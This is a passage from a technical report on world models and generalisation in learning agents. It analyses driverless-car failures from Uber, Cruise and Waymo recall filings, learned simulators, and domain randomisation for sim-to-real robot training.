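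Later methods supply the missing information in other ways. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) learns which parts of a camera image matter, and outperformed both an ordinary imitation learner and one trained on randomised scenes. It can't try every possible choice of what to ignore, because its image representation has 153,600 numbers, which gives $2^{153{,}600}$ choices.

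Researchers still disagree about what to call this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* notes that one earlier work rejected causal confusion as the explanation and attributed the problem to the imitator's own actions, which lead it into unfamiliar situations. Both descriptions seem to fit the brake light case. The paper also reports that each known version of the problem has needed its own fix, unless an expert is available to correct the agent as it acts, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another version.

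### Does competence require a good model?

There is a serious argument that these failures should disappear as agents become more capable, because an agent that does well in enough changed environments must have learned how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this premise in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

One result concerns an agent that makes a single decision, which affects its reward but not the rest of the environment. Somebody changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable all or some of the time, and tells the agent about the change. If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices alone determine a causal model of everything that affects the reward. A causal model predicts the effects of interventions as well as the patterns that hold without them. The result holds for almost all environments in which changes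 can alter the best decision.

The proof looks for the changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. The flooded road shows how this works. Suppose the car can't sense rain, but its owners tell it that heavy rain will now precede a share $p$ of its encounters with standing water. Light rain is harmless, and $r$ is the risk of deep water after heavy rain. Driving through earns $1 - 101rp$ on average, so an optimal car starts to reroute at

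$$p = \frac{1}{101\,r}.$$

If the car switches at 49.5%, an observer can conclude from its policy that $r$ is 2%, even though the car has no rain sensor and may contain no number labelled "risk after heavy rain". A car with model A, in which heavy rain is harmless, would never switch.

Real agents aren't optimal, so Richens and Everitt also allow an average regret of up to $\delta$. When $\delta$ is small, the error in the recovered model grows roughly in proportion to it. In the example, a car with a regret of at most 0.1 might switch a little early or late, and the observer would infer a risk between 1.8% and 2.2%. With a regret of at most 0.01, the range shrinks to between 1.98% and 2.02%.

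*General agents contain world models* reaches a similar conclusion for agents that act many times, but it relies on a variety of goals instead of environments. It assumes that the agent sees the full state and that the environment has finitely many states, fixed rules, and a way to get from any state to any other. The observer recovers the transition model.

The method is to give the agent a choice of two goals. Suppose the car can recover from deep water and try again. It is told to cross 100 times after heavy rain and to hit deep water either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. If the risk of hitting deep water is 2% per crossing, "more than 0" succeeds 87% of the time, so a good agent prefers it to "at most 0". The agent switches to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 2, which shows that its policy reflects a risk of about 2 in 100. A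 car with model A would choose "at most 0" and usually fail.

Let $n$ be the greatest depth of goal the agent can handle, meaning the number of sub-goals it must achieve in sequence, and let $\delta$ now be its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability $\hat P$ is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

To estimate a 2% risk to within one percentage point, the bound requires a perfect agent to handle goals with 393 sub-goals. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one must handle goals with 785. Long-term competence therefore requires a good model, even if the agent often fails, but rare events are the last thing the agent has to learn. An agent that masters only goals for its next step needs no model, and the paper proves that no model can be recovered from its policy.

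The proof relies on a worst-case failure rate, but the result seems to hold under weaker conditions. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Cifuentes shows that the result also holds for agents that act randomly, provided their failure rate is below one half, but the model recovered from them is less accurate.

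### What good training results don't establish

These theorems are sound, but they assume the broad competence that a developer would like to prove. A car with model A has no regret on roads with light rain. If heavy rain precedes every encounter, it loses 1.02 per encounter compared with rerouting. The car never met the theorems' condition of low regret when the environment changes, and no check on the training roads could have shown whether it did.

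The requirement for diverse goals is similarly unmet, because the CoinRun agent trained on only one reward. Its ability to avoid monsters is evidence that it learned something about how they move, but nobody had tested whether it could go to the coin when the coin was not at the end of the level. A better model of the monsters would only help it reach the end more reliably, even when the coin was elsewhere.

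An agent that can achieve any goal in its current environment may still fail in a new one. *General agents contain world models* notes that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge. If two features always appear together, such as a car's pressed brake pedal and lit brake light, the transition model can be the same whichever one causes the other. An agent could therefore achieve every goal in the car without knowing whether disconnecting the light would release the brake.

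On most roads, a car can't observe everything that matters to its decisions. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study what an agent needs when it isn't told which environment it is in. Suppose standing water looks the same in two places, but it is always shallow in one and deep 2% of the time in the other. Compared with the best action in each place, a car that drives through with probability $q$ loses $1-q$ in the first and $1.02q$ in the second. It can keep both losses below 0.5 only if $q$ differs between the two places, and because the water looks the same, its memory has to differ too. Yamin and colleagues prove that this difference in memory is necessary for any agent that is nearly optimal in environments that require different actions in the same observed state.

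The theorem specifies what a successful agent must remember, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will have a chance to learn it. If nothing in the car's history indicates where it is, memory can't help, and the car can't behave near-optimally in both places.

### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

A developer might only want to predict what the agent will do after a particular change to its environment, rather than obtain a full model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine how well past behaviour can be used to make that prediction. They make the generous assumption, which they call grounding, that the agent's model is exactly right about the effects of every decision in the training environment.

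In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure level. Patients who had this level and recovered made up 40% of the total with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. A second drug now holds every patient's blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

For the other 60% of patients, the training data don't show what either treatment would do at the new blood pressure. The AI might believe that all of them would recover or that none would. Its estimate of overall recovery could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% for treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% for treatment 0. The advantage of treatment 1 lies between

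$$40 - 80 = -40 \quad\text{and}\quad 100 - 20 = 80$$

percentage points. The ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on all the training data and recommend opposite treatments.

If the treatments don't affect blood pressure and the observer knows nothing else about the patients, the observer can rule out a treatment only when more than half of the training patients already had the new blood pressure. If fewer did, even a treatment that always worked for those patients might be the worse treatment for everyone else. Heavy rain preceded only 5% of the car's encounters in the first region, so its record there isn't enough to determine what it would do if heavy rain preceded all of them.

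Knowing less makes the range wider. If the AI's model can be off by 10% of the probability, the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −55 and 88 points. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, the range is −100 to 100 and its past behaviour is no guide. The AI may also have learned a substitute goal that merely correlates with recovery. If an observer can assume nothing about that correlation, the range is again −100 to 100.

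However, evidence from several environments and assumptions about causes can both narrow the range. For example, if the observer of the car can assume that rain affects depth the same way everywhere, the 5% of cases after heavy rain provide information about the rest.

These limits apply to an observer who allows every model that fits the behaviour. Brown and Young's agents show that training doesn't select among those models at random. They also built a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history by simulating how a few numbers, such as the value the agent places on red or on crosses, change as it learns. They fitted the method to 298 agents, and it predicted preferences well even for types of training history left out of the fitting. So far it has worked on coloured shapes in small mazes, where the researchers knew in advance which features an agent might come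 to value.

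## Failures of driverless cars

When a driverless car makes a dangerous mistake on an American road, the best public account is often a recall filing. On this short form, the company tells the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, what its cars did and how it will fix them. Filings seldom reveal how the software was trained. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, so any diagnosis of these cases is an inference. It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from reinforcement learning, because a driverless car combines learned parts with hand-written rules.

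Classifying each car's mistake is still useful. A fact that mattered may have been hidden from the car's sensors, or its software may have had no category for something the sensors detected. Both are faults in the car's model of the road or in the model's inputs. If the car recognised the hazard but responded badly, the model may have been fine and the rule for choosing actions wrong.

### Tempe and San Francisco

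Investigators learned much more about the software in two older cases. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. Hard braking from that speed stops a car in about 30 metres.

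The software spent most of those seconds switching her classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path from scratch. It treated an unknown object with no history as stationary, and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would stay in its lane. As a result, it never detected that a single object was steadily crossing the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that she was in the car's path. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

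Few real crashes are likely to show misspecification more clearly. The sensors detected Herzberg, but the software's possible explanations did not include the correct one, and more driving would not have added it. The one-second delay was a separate fault in the response. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road, rather than either software fault, as the probable cause, and found that Uber's poor safety procedures contributed. Uber later changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its class changed, and it removed the delay. When Uber replayed the recorded data through the new version, the software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The replay tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one helped.

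The second case is harder to classify. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. In a recall filing for 950 cars, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so it moved the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still.

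Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the side but dangerous with a person under the car. Cruise's software treated the two situations as the same, which is an example of state aliasing. The sensors were only partly to blame. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired, found that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them.

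Cruise estimated that a similar collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles, so a fleet like Cruise's would more likely than not have driven that far without encountering one.

### A bus the car had already stopped for

American school buses signal traffic to stop by flashing red lights and extending a stop sign. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses, then drove past while the signals were still on. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software feature keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking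 the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the path.

The car had therefore detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. It misjudged another driver's intentions, which no sensor can observe, so the error was partly about hidden state. But the error led to a violation only because the software also prioritized getting out of the way over staying put. Waymo's fix reversed that priority. The filing mentions "other enhancements" around school buses but no correction to the predictions, so the predictions may still be wrong but no longer do harm, at least in this situation.

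Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release went out widely. The company installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The incident that started the federal investigation may have had a different cause. According to NHTSA, the car approached from a side street on the right of the bus and passed in front of it. Waymo told reporters at the time that the car couldn't see the lights or the stop sign from that angle. If so, the crucial fact was hidden from the car. However, a school bus standing in the road is still fairly good evidence that children are getting on or off, and a car with a good model of school buses would have acted on that evidence.

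Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after the fix. In Austin on 12 January 2026, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its signals on. It then asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. This account is preliminary, but it points to a fault that the recall did not address, in which the car requests information it lacks and a remote worker gives the wrong answer.

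How much weight should the answer have had? Suppose the car was 95% sure that the signals were on, and remote workers answer correctly 98% of the time. By the belief update described at the start, the probability that the signals were on after a "No" is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 28\%.$$

A car that reasoned this way would have stayed where it was or asked again. The figures are invented, and the real car may have been much less sure at the start. But if it treats the worker's reply as conclusive, its model of its sources of information is wrong.

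In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall of 2,895 cars had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had counted came after Waymo completed the fix. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

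Incidents continued after the fix, but the fact that most of them came after it doesn't establish that the fix was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and roughly six months of school followed before the summer. If the fix had done nothing and the fleet had stayed the same size, about three-quarters of the incidents over those eight months would have come after it. A share only a little above half would mean that the rate had fallen substantially.

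### Water the car had detected

The flooded road used as an example throughout this report has a real counterpart. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during severe weather. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", so it apparently did not mistake the water for wet tarmac. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars.

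This counts against explaining the failure simply as a case of hidden state. The car detected the water and the possibility that it was too deep. The exact depth may well have been hidden, since "potentially" suggests that the car was uncertain, but an agent that is uncertain about something this dangerous should usually stop. Uncertainty about depth therefore doesn't explain why the car went in.

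One clue is that Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways". Stopping on a fast road is dangerous in itself, because somebody may hit the car from behind. In the running example, driving through earned an average of $1 - 101p$, where $p$ is the probability that the water is deep, and taking another road earned 0. Suppose that on a fast road the alternative is to stop in the lane, and that this costs $c$. Driving through is then better whenever

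$$1 - 101p > -c, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{1 + c}{101}.$$

If $c$ is 5, the threshold rises from about 1% to about 6%. A car that correctly estimated the risk at 2% would drive into the water on a fast road but not on a slow one, even though its model of floods had no errors. The fault would be in the value its designers had placed on stopping, or in the lack of a third option, such as pulling onto the verge.

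A wrong model could produce the same behaviour. The car might have underestimated how often water like that is deep, or it might have predicted that slowing down would make the crossing safe, as it does on a wet road. The filing doesn't favour any of these explanations over the others, but it does show that the software had some information about floods.

On the day of the event, Waymo first responded by restricting driving at times and in areas where fast roads were more likely to flood, using weather information and changes to its maps. In effect, the company's operations staff supplied the rain variable that the car in the example lacked. Waymo had yet to repair the software, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing the repair.

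### Cones, closed lanes and a moving roadblock

Waymo's cars had three rounds of failures at closed freeway lanes, and Waymo made a repair after each. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first two. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered planned construction zones a total of six times. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

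Waymo says the software in the Bay Area cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first fault can occur even when a car has a good model of the road. For example, it might swerve through a row of cones to get away from a braking truck because it ranked the dangers badly. If the car doesn't recognise the construction zone, however, it has no basis for predicting that workers will be in the lane.

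Waymo's remedy addressed both possibilities. The company improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. It also arranged to identify planned roadworks in advance and to give remote staff more ways to help. This was sensible engineering, but even complete success would not have revealed which fault was responsible. Waymo's cars began to return to the freeways on 25 June.

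All 13 of these entries happened on three days. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a layout of signs or cones that one car misreads can also be misread by the next, whereas human drivers mostly misread cones for unrelated reasons. The 13 incidents are therefore weaker statistical evidence than 13 independent mistakes would be, and they may come from only two or three confusing places.

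The third round came in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", so the last three cars entered lanes marked off with cones three days after the update. The same article quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which is again consistent with both explanations.

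The day after those three entries, another Waymo tried to overtake a rolling roadblock. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* explains that in this manoeuvre, a California police car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane, so that nobody can pass and the road ahead empties. The Waymo drove onto the shoulder to get by, until the police blocked its way. Hogan, who wrote the article, did not know what a rolling roadblock was on first encountering one, but guessed that it was best to stay behind.

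Of the incidents in the Waymo record, this one looks the most like a missing category. The police car and the traffic held up behind it were in plain view, but the Waymo car apparently lacked the concept that a moving vehicle can close a road. A human driver who also lacks it can rely on a broad understanding of what police officers want, which is hard to write down as a rule and may be rare in driving data. Still, no official account describes how the software interpreted the scene, and a car that recognised the roadblock but gave priority to keeping up speed would have done the same thing.

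California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo soon suspended freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. It was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem and reported no collisions or injuries from it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

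Published figures for the size of these recalls differ. Rivers gives 4,488 cars for each, apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway* mentions a report of 3,871. That number matches the June filing and was probably copied from it, so 4,488 is the better figure.

### An officer out of sight

The recall over hand-directed traffic is the most plausible example of a hidden-state failure. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. An officer's order to wait still applies if a van passes in front of the officer, but the car's latest camera image doesn't show the order, so the car needs memory to behave correctly.

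Besides remembering an officer's order to stop, a driverless car needs the right model of how long such orders last. Suppose that officers release waiting traffic with a probability of 2% in any given second. Five seconds after losing sight of the officer, a car with a correct model would be $0.98^5 \approx 90\%$ sure that it must still wait. A car whose model put the chance of release at 30% a second would be only 17% sure, even though it remembered the order. An observer couldn't tell this car from one with no memory. Waymo completed an update for the problem on 6 November, but it isn't clear from the public descriptions whether the fault was in the cars' memory or in their model of how long orders last.

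In another case, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Claims Journal reports that both federal agencies are investigating. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall parked SUV and that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. No sensor on the car could have detected the child earlier, but a good world model would predict that children may be behind parked cars near a school at drop-off time. It is still unclear whether 17 mph was a reasonable speed given what the car couldn't see.

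### Crash rates

Waymo says that the same fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers quotes in the report on the recalls. The company explained its methods most fully in an earlier comparison, which Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. That comparison covered 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities.

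Researchers counted the crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA and divided by the miles driven. For human drivers, they used police records of crashes in the same areas and estimates of how far people drive there. They adjusted for minor crashes that people don't report to the police, which make human drivers look safer than they are, and for Waymo's cars driving mostly in dense city streets, where crashes are more common. After these adjustments, the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury per mile than human drivers. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because serious crashes are rare.

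Even the low end of that range is a large improvement, and it is hard to think of an error in the benchmark that would reverse it. Most criticisms concern what the comparison leaves out. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a driverless car could beat it and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver in a modern car. The company under test also did much of the work itself. Deaths are too rare to support firm conclusions. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen argue that a safe driverless car must also meet legal and ethical constraints, which a low average risk doesn't guarantee.

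Two of the 2025 study's omissions matter most for the failures described here. The study covered surface streets but not freeways, where all of the closed-lane incidents happened. Applying its result to freeways would mean assuming that the cars drive equally well on both, much as the car in the earlier example applied its estimate of flood risk from a dry region to a wet one. The study also counted only crashes, and a crash rate does not include the 12 school-bus citations or the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes, because none of them led to a collision.

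Suppose these failures began to cause crashes, and a driverless fleet averaged five serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Suppose also that one of the five happened in a closed lane. If closed lanes and the roads around them make up 0.1% of the distance, and human drivers crash there at their usual rate, they would have 0.1 crashes there. The fleet would then be 95% safer than human drivers overall but ten times as dangerous near closed lanes. A passenger choosing a taxi would reasonably care most about the overall crash rate, while a road worker behind the cones would care about the rate near closed lanes.

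Comparisons with human drivers should also cover rare failures, where people don't always do better. Five human drivers passed the same school bus in Austin on the morning the Waymo did. Before deciding on its recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, though the filing gives no figures. Waymo's cars were quite possibly passing buses less often than people were. Regulators can still reasonably demand more of the software, because a company can correct the same mistake in thousands of cars within two weeks, which is impossible with human drivers.

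### Testing in learned simulators

Developers can't wait for a real flood to test each software change, so they do much of their testing in simulation. The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive through the new version, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. Replay becomes unrealistic when the new version drives differently from the recorded car, because the other road users still move exactly as they did in the recording. A driver who would have braked for the car runs into it instead.

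Learned simulators replace the recording with a model, trained on real traffic, that predicts how other road users would react. Newer ones, like the Waymo simulator described earlier, also generate what the car's cameras and laser scanners would detect. An engineer can take a recorded drive, flood the road or add a row of cones, and run different versions of the software through the same few seconds as often as necessary.

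All of this helps only if a car that does well in the simulator also does well on the road. One kind of evidence for that is how closely the simulator matches real traffic. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali et al., 2023) presents a public competition in which each simulator receives about a second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score depends on how well those versions match what really happened, in features such as speed, distance between vehicles and collisions. A high score is good evidence that a simulator reproduces ordinary traffic. But because the score is an average over recorded scenes, a simulator could score almost perfectly without ever correctly predicting what happens in a flood.

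Paired tests check a simulator more directly. The driverless-truck company Waabi drives a real truck through a scenario, reproduces the scenario in its simulator and compares the two paths. In 2025 it reported a 99.7% match. Waabi was evaluating its own product, and the figure covers only scenarios it could safely stage with a real truck.

Research on driving with world models is often never tested on real roads. In *AdaWM*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a learned world model to train a car in CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator. The car learned to turn right at a crossroads, then had to turn left in similar traffic. Its performance dropped at first whatever they retrained, but it recovered fastest when they updated only the world model, which suggests that the model's predictions about approaching vehicles no longer fitted the task. Their method estimates whether the model or the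 policy is less suited to the new task and updates that one first. It completed more routes than the methods they compared it with. This is useful evidence about how to repair a model, but an experiment in simulation can't show whether the results carry over to real streets.

The most convincing evidence would be a prediction about a particular failure. A developer would estimate in simulation how often a new release will enter a closed lane, then release it and count how often it does. None of Waymo's filings contains such an estimate. In the school-bus filing, the company reports that it deployed the fix after "successful validation" but does not describe the validation, and cars continued to pass buses. In the Austin case, at least, the car stopped correctly and then acted on a remote worker's mistake. A better simulation of traffic would not have helped, since a test could have caught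 the failure only if it had included remote workers and their error rate.

Waymo's simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac leaves a similar gap, because cars drive slowly there and can safely stop. The San Antonio car was on a fast road, and Waymo's recall concerns only such roads. Waymo may well have simulated flooded fast roads too, but the San Antonio car would have passed a test of whether the software recognises a flood, because it did recognise the one it met. To catch the fault, the test needed to include fast traffic behind the car as well as water in front of it.

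## Robots trained in simulation

A robot that learns to walk by trial and error falls thousands of times, so engineers usually do most of the training in a simulator. The simulator is generally a hand-written physics program, and a policy trained in it may depend on whatever the program gets wrong. Researchers call the difference between the simulated and the real environment the *reality gap*. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from the *performance gap*, the difference between a policy's return in the simulator and on the real robot. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, if the policy doesn't rely on the details that the simulator gets wrong.

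*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) evaluates a policy by its regret on the real robot. This is a better measure than the performance gap between simulation and reality, which Aljalbout and colleagues aim to make as small as possible, because a robot that stands still in both environments may have no gap at all.

### Wrong simulators and incomplete ones

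A simulator has adjustable settings for quantities such as friction and mass, and together the possible settings make up its model class. It is misspecified if none of them matches the real robot, and underspecified if the engineers' measurements leave several open. *Physical AI* (2026) makes much the same division, between parameters that are off and mechanisms that are missing. Many of the causes that Aljalbout and colleagues list can be sorted this way:

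| Source of the gap | What simulators usually assume | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Objects touch at points, and friction follows a simple rule | Wrong |
| Flexible parts | Links and joints are perfectly rigid | Wrong |
| Motors | Torque follows the command instantly and in proportion | Wrong |
| Battery | The voltage never drops under load | Wrong |
| Friction, mass and payload | Each has a value that the engineers must supply | Incomplete |
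| Wear | The robot's properties never change | Either |

Wear on a robot can make a simulator's settings out of date or introduce behavior that the simulator can't represent. If a joint gets stiffer and the simulator has a stiffness setting, engineers only need to update its value. If the joint develops some play and the simulator treats every joint as perfectly tight, changing the settings can't reproduce that looseness.

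Engineers can turn a misspecified simulator into an underspecified one. For example, a simulator that assumes motors respond instantly is misspecified if the real motor lags by 20 milliseconds. Adding a parameter for the lag lets the simulator match the motor, but the simulator is underspecified until someone measures the lag. This is usually an improvement, because the two main training methods handle an unknown parameter value far better than a missing mechanism.

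A policy trained in simulation may also face partial observability for the first time when it moves to a real robot. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* that a simulator often gives the policy the complete state, while real sensors leave some of it out.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains one policy across many settings of the simulator:

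1. The engineers choose a range for each setting, such as friction between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value for every setting.
3. The policy acts without knowing these values, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its average return over all the draws.
4. The engineers run the finished policy on the real robot without further training.

The randomised simulator is an underspecified POMDP in the sense described earlier, and the values it draws are hidden state.

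Suppose a robot has to push a puck so that it slides half a metre. A puck that leaves the robot at speed $v$ slides a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction and $g$ is 9.8. The right speed is 1.4 metres per second on the most slippery table in the range and 1.98 on the roughest. A policy without memory has to use the same speed on every table. The best compromise, about 1.6, sends the puck 17 cm too far on the first table and leaves it 17 cm short on the second.

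A policy with memory can start with a gentle practice push if the task allows one. At 1 metre per second, the puck slides 26 cm on the most slippery table and 13 cm on the roughest, so the robot can work out the friction from the distance and get the next push right.

Sometimes a robot can't be controlled without memory. For example, a balancing robot might have a tilt $x$ that doubles at every step unless its motor corrects it, and a motor that may be wired either way round. If the policy always pushes by $kx$, the tilt grows by a factor of $2 + k$ with one wiring and $2 - k$ with the other. These average 2, so at least one is 2 or more, and with that wiring the robot falls over. A robot that remembers its last tilt and push can work out the wiring from how it moved. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) gives sets of systems that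 a single linear controller can stabilise only if it has memory.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much return domain randomisation loses in an ideal case. They assume that training finds the best possible policy with memory, that one of the simulator's settings exactly matches the real robot, and that the robot can always get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. With finitely many settings, the return lost over $H$ steps grows at most roughly as $\sqrt{H}$. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 therefore cuts the limit on the loss per step by a factor of about ten. But if the robot can't always recover, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$, which is the worst rate possible for any policy. This can happen because the robot learns about its surroundings by trying actions, and some of them may leave it in a state it can't get out of.

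The assumption that one training setting matches the real robot can fail in two ways. First, the range of settings may be too narrow. If the real table's friction is 0.1, the practice push slides 51 cm, further than any in training. A policy that responds as it would to the most slippery table in training will push at 1.4 m/s and send the puck a metre. Widening the range of friction values in training fixes this.

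The other failure is harder to fix. Suppose the real puck meets more friction at higher speeds, so that it behaves as if friction were 0.2 in the practice push and 0.3 in the main one. The policy infers a friction of 0.2 and pushes at 1.4 m/s, and the puck stops after 33 cm. No single friction value reproduces both pushes, so no range of values, however wide, includes the real table.

Da and colleagues report that heavy randomisation can also destabilise training until it fails altogether. Automatic domain randomisation avoids some of this by starting with narrow ranges and widening them as the policy improves. Someone still has to choose the possible settings, and a policy trained to do well on average may do badly in rare ones, which is the argument for worst-case planning.

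### Teacher–student training and rapid adaptation

A policy trained by domain randomisation has to discover for itself what its history reveals. The engineers can give it more help, because their simulator knows the hidden values. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used this to train a four-legged robot called the A1. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation, and it works in three steps:

1. *Train a teacher.* The simulator randomises the payload, the friction, the strength of the motors and other hidden values $e$. An encoder compresses them into a short code, $z = \mu(e)$. The policy receives this code along with the sensor readings and learns to walk by reinforcement learning.
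2. *Train a student.* A second network $\phi$ receives only the recent history $h$ of sensor readings and actions, covering about half a second, and learns to predict the teacher's code by minimising
$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\phi(h) - \mu(e)\big\|^2.$$
3. *Run both on the robot.* Nobody knows the hidden values there, so the student supplies its estimate of the code and the policy walks as if it had been given the real one.

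In a common variant, the student is a complete policy that learns to copy the teacher's actions.

Like domain randomisation, this method assumes that the real robot lies within the range of settings used in training. It also assumes that the hidden values can be inferred from the sensor history. A heavy payload affects that history because the legs move less for the same command, but a patch of ice has no effect until the robot reaches it. When the history doesn't determine the hidden values, the student predicts the average of the codes that fit it, since that minimises the squared error. The average of the codes for "ice" and "dry ground" may not suit either surface.

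A subtler problem is that the teacher is given the hidden values, so it gains nothing by testing for them, and a student that copies it won't learn to test for them either. In the puck example, the teacher gets the first push right and never makes a practice push. The student has no history before the first push, so it learns the teacher's average speed of about 1.7, which sends the puck 24 cm too far on the most slippery table. With ordinary domain randomisation, a policy with memory can learn to make a practice push because doing so earns more reward. Walking robots mostly avoid this problem because every step tests the ground.

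### From the first pucks to humanoids

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces the idea of randomising simulations to 1995, when researchers added random noise to a robot's simulated sensors and motors while it learned. Later methods vary the settings of the simulator itself. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), a real robot arm had to push a puck to a target. A policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, one without memory succeeded in 67% of 12, and one trained without randomisation failed in all 10.

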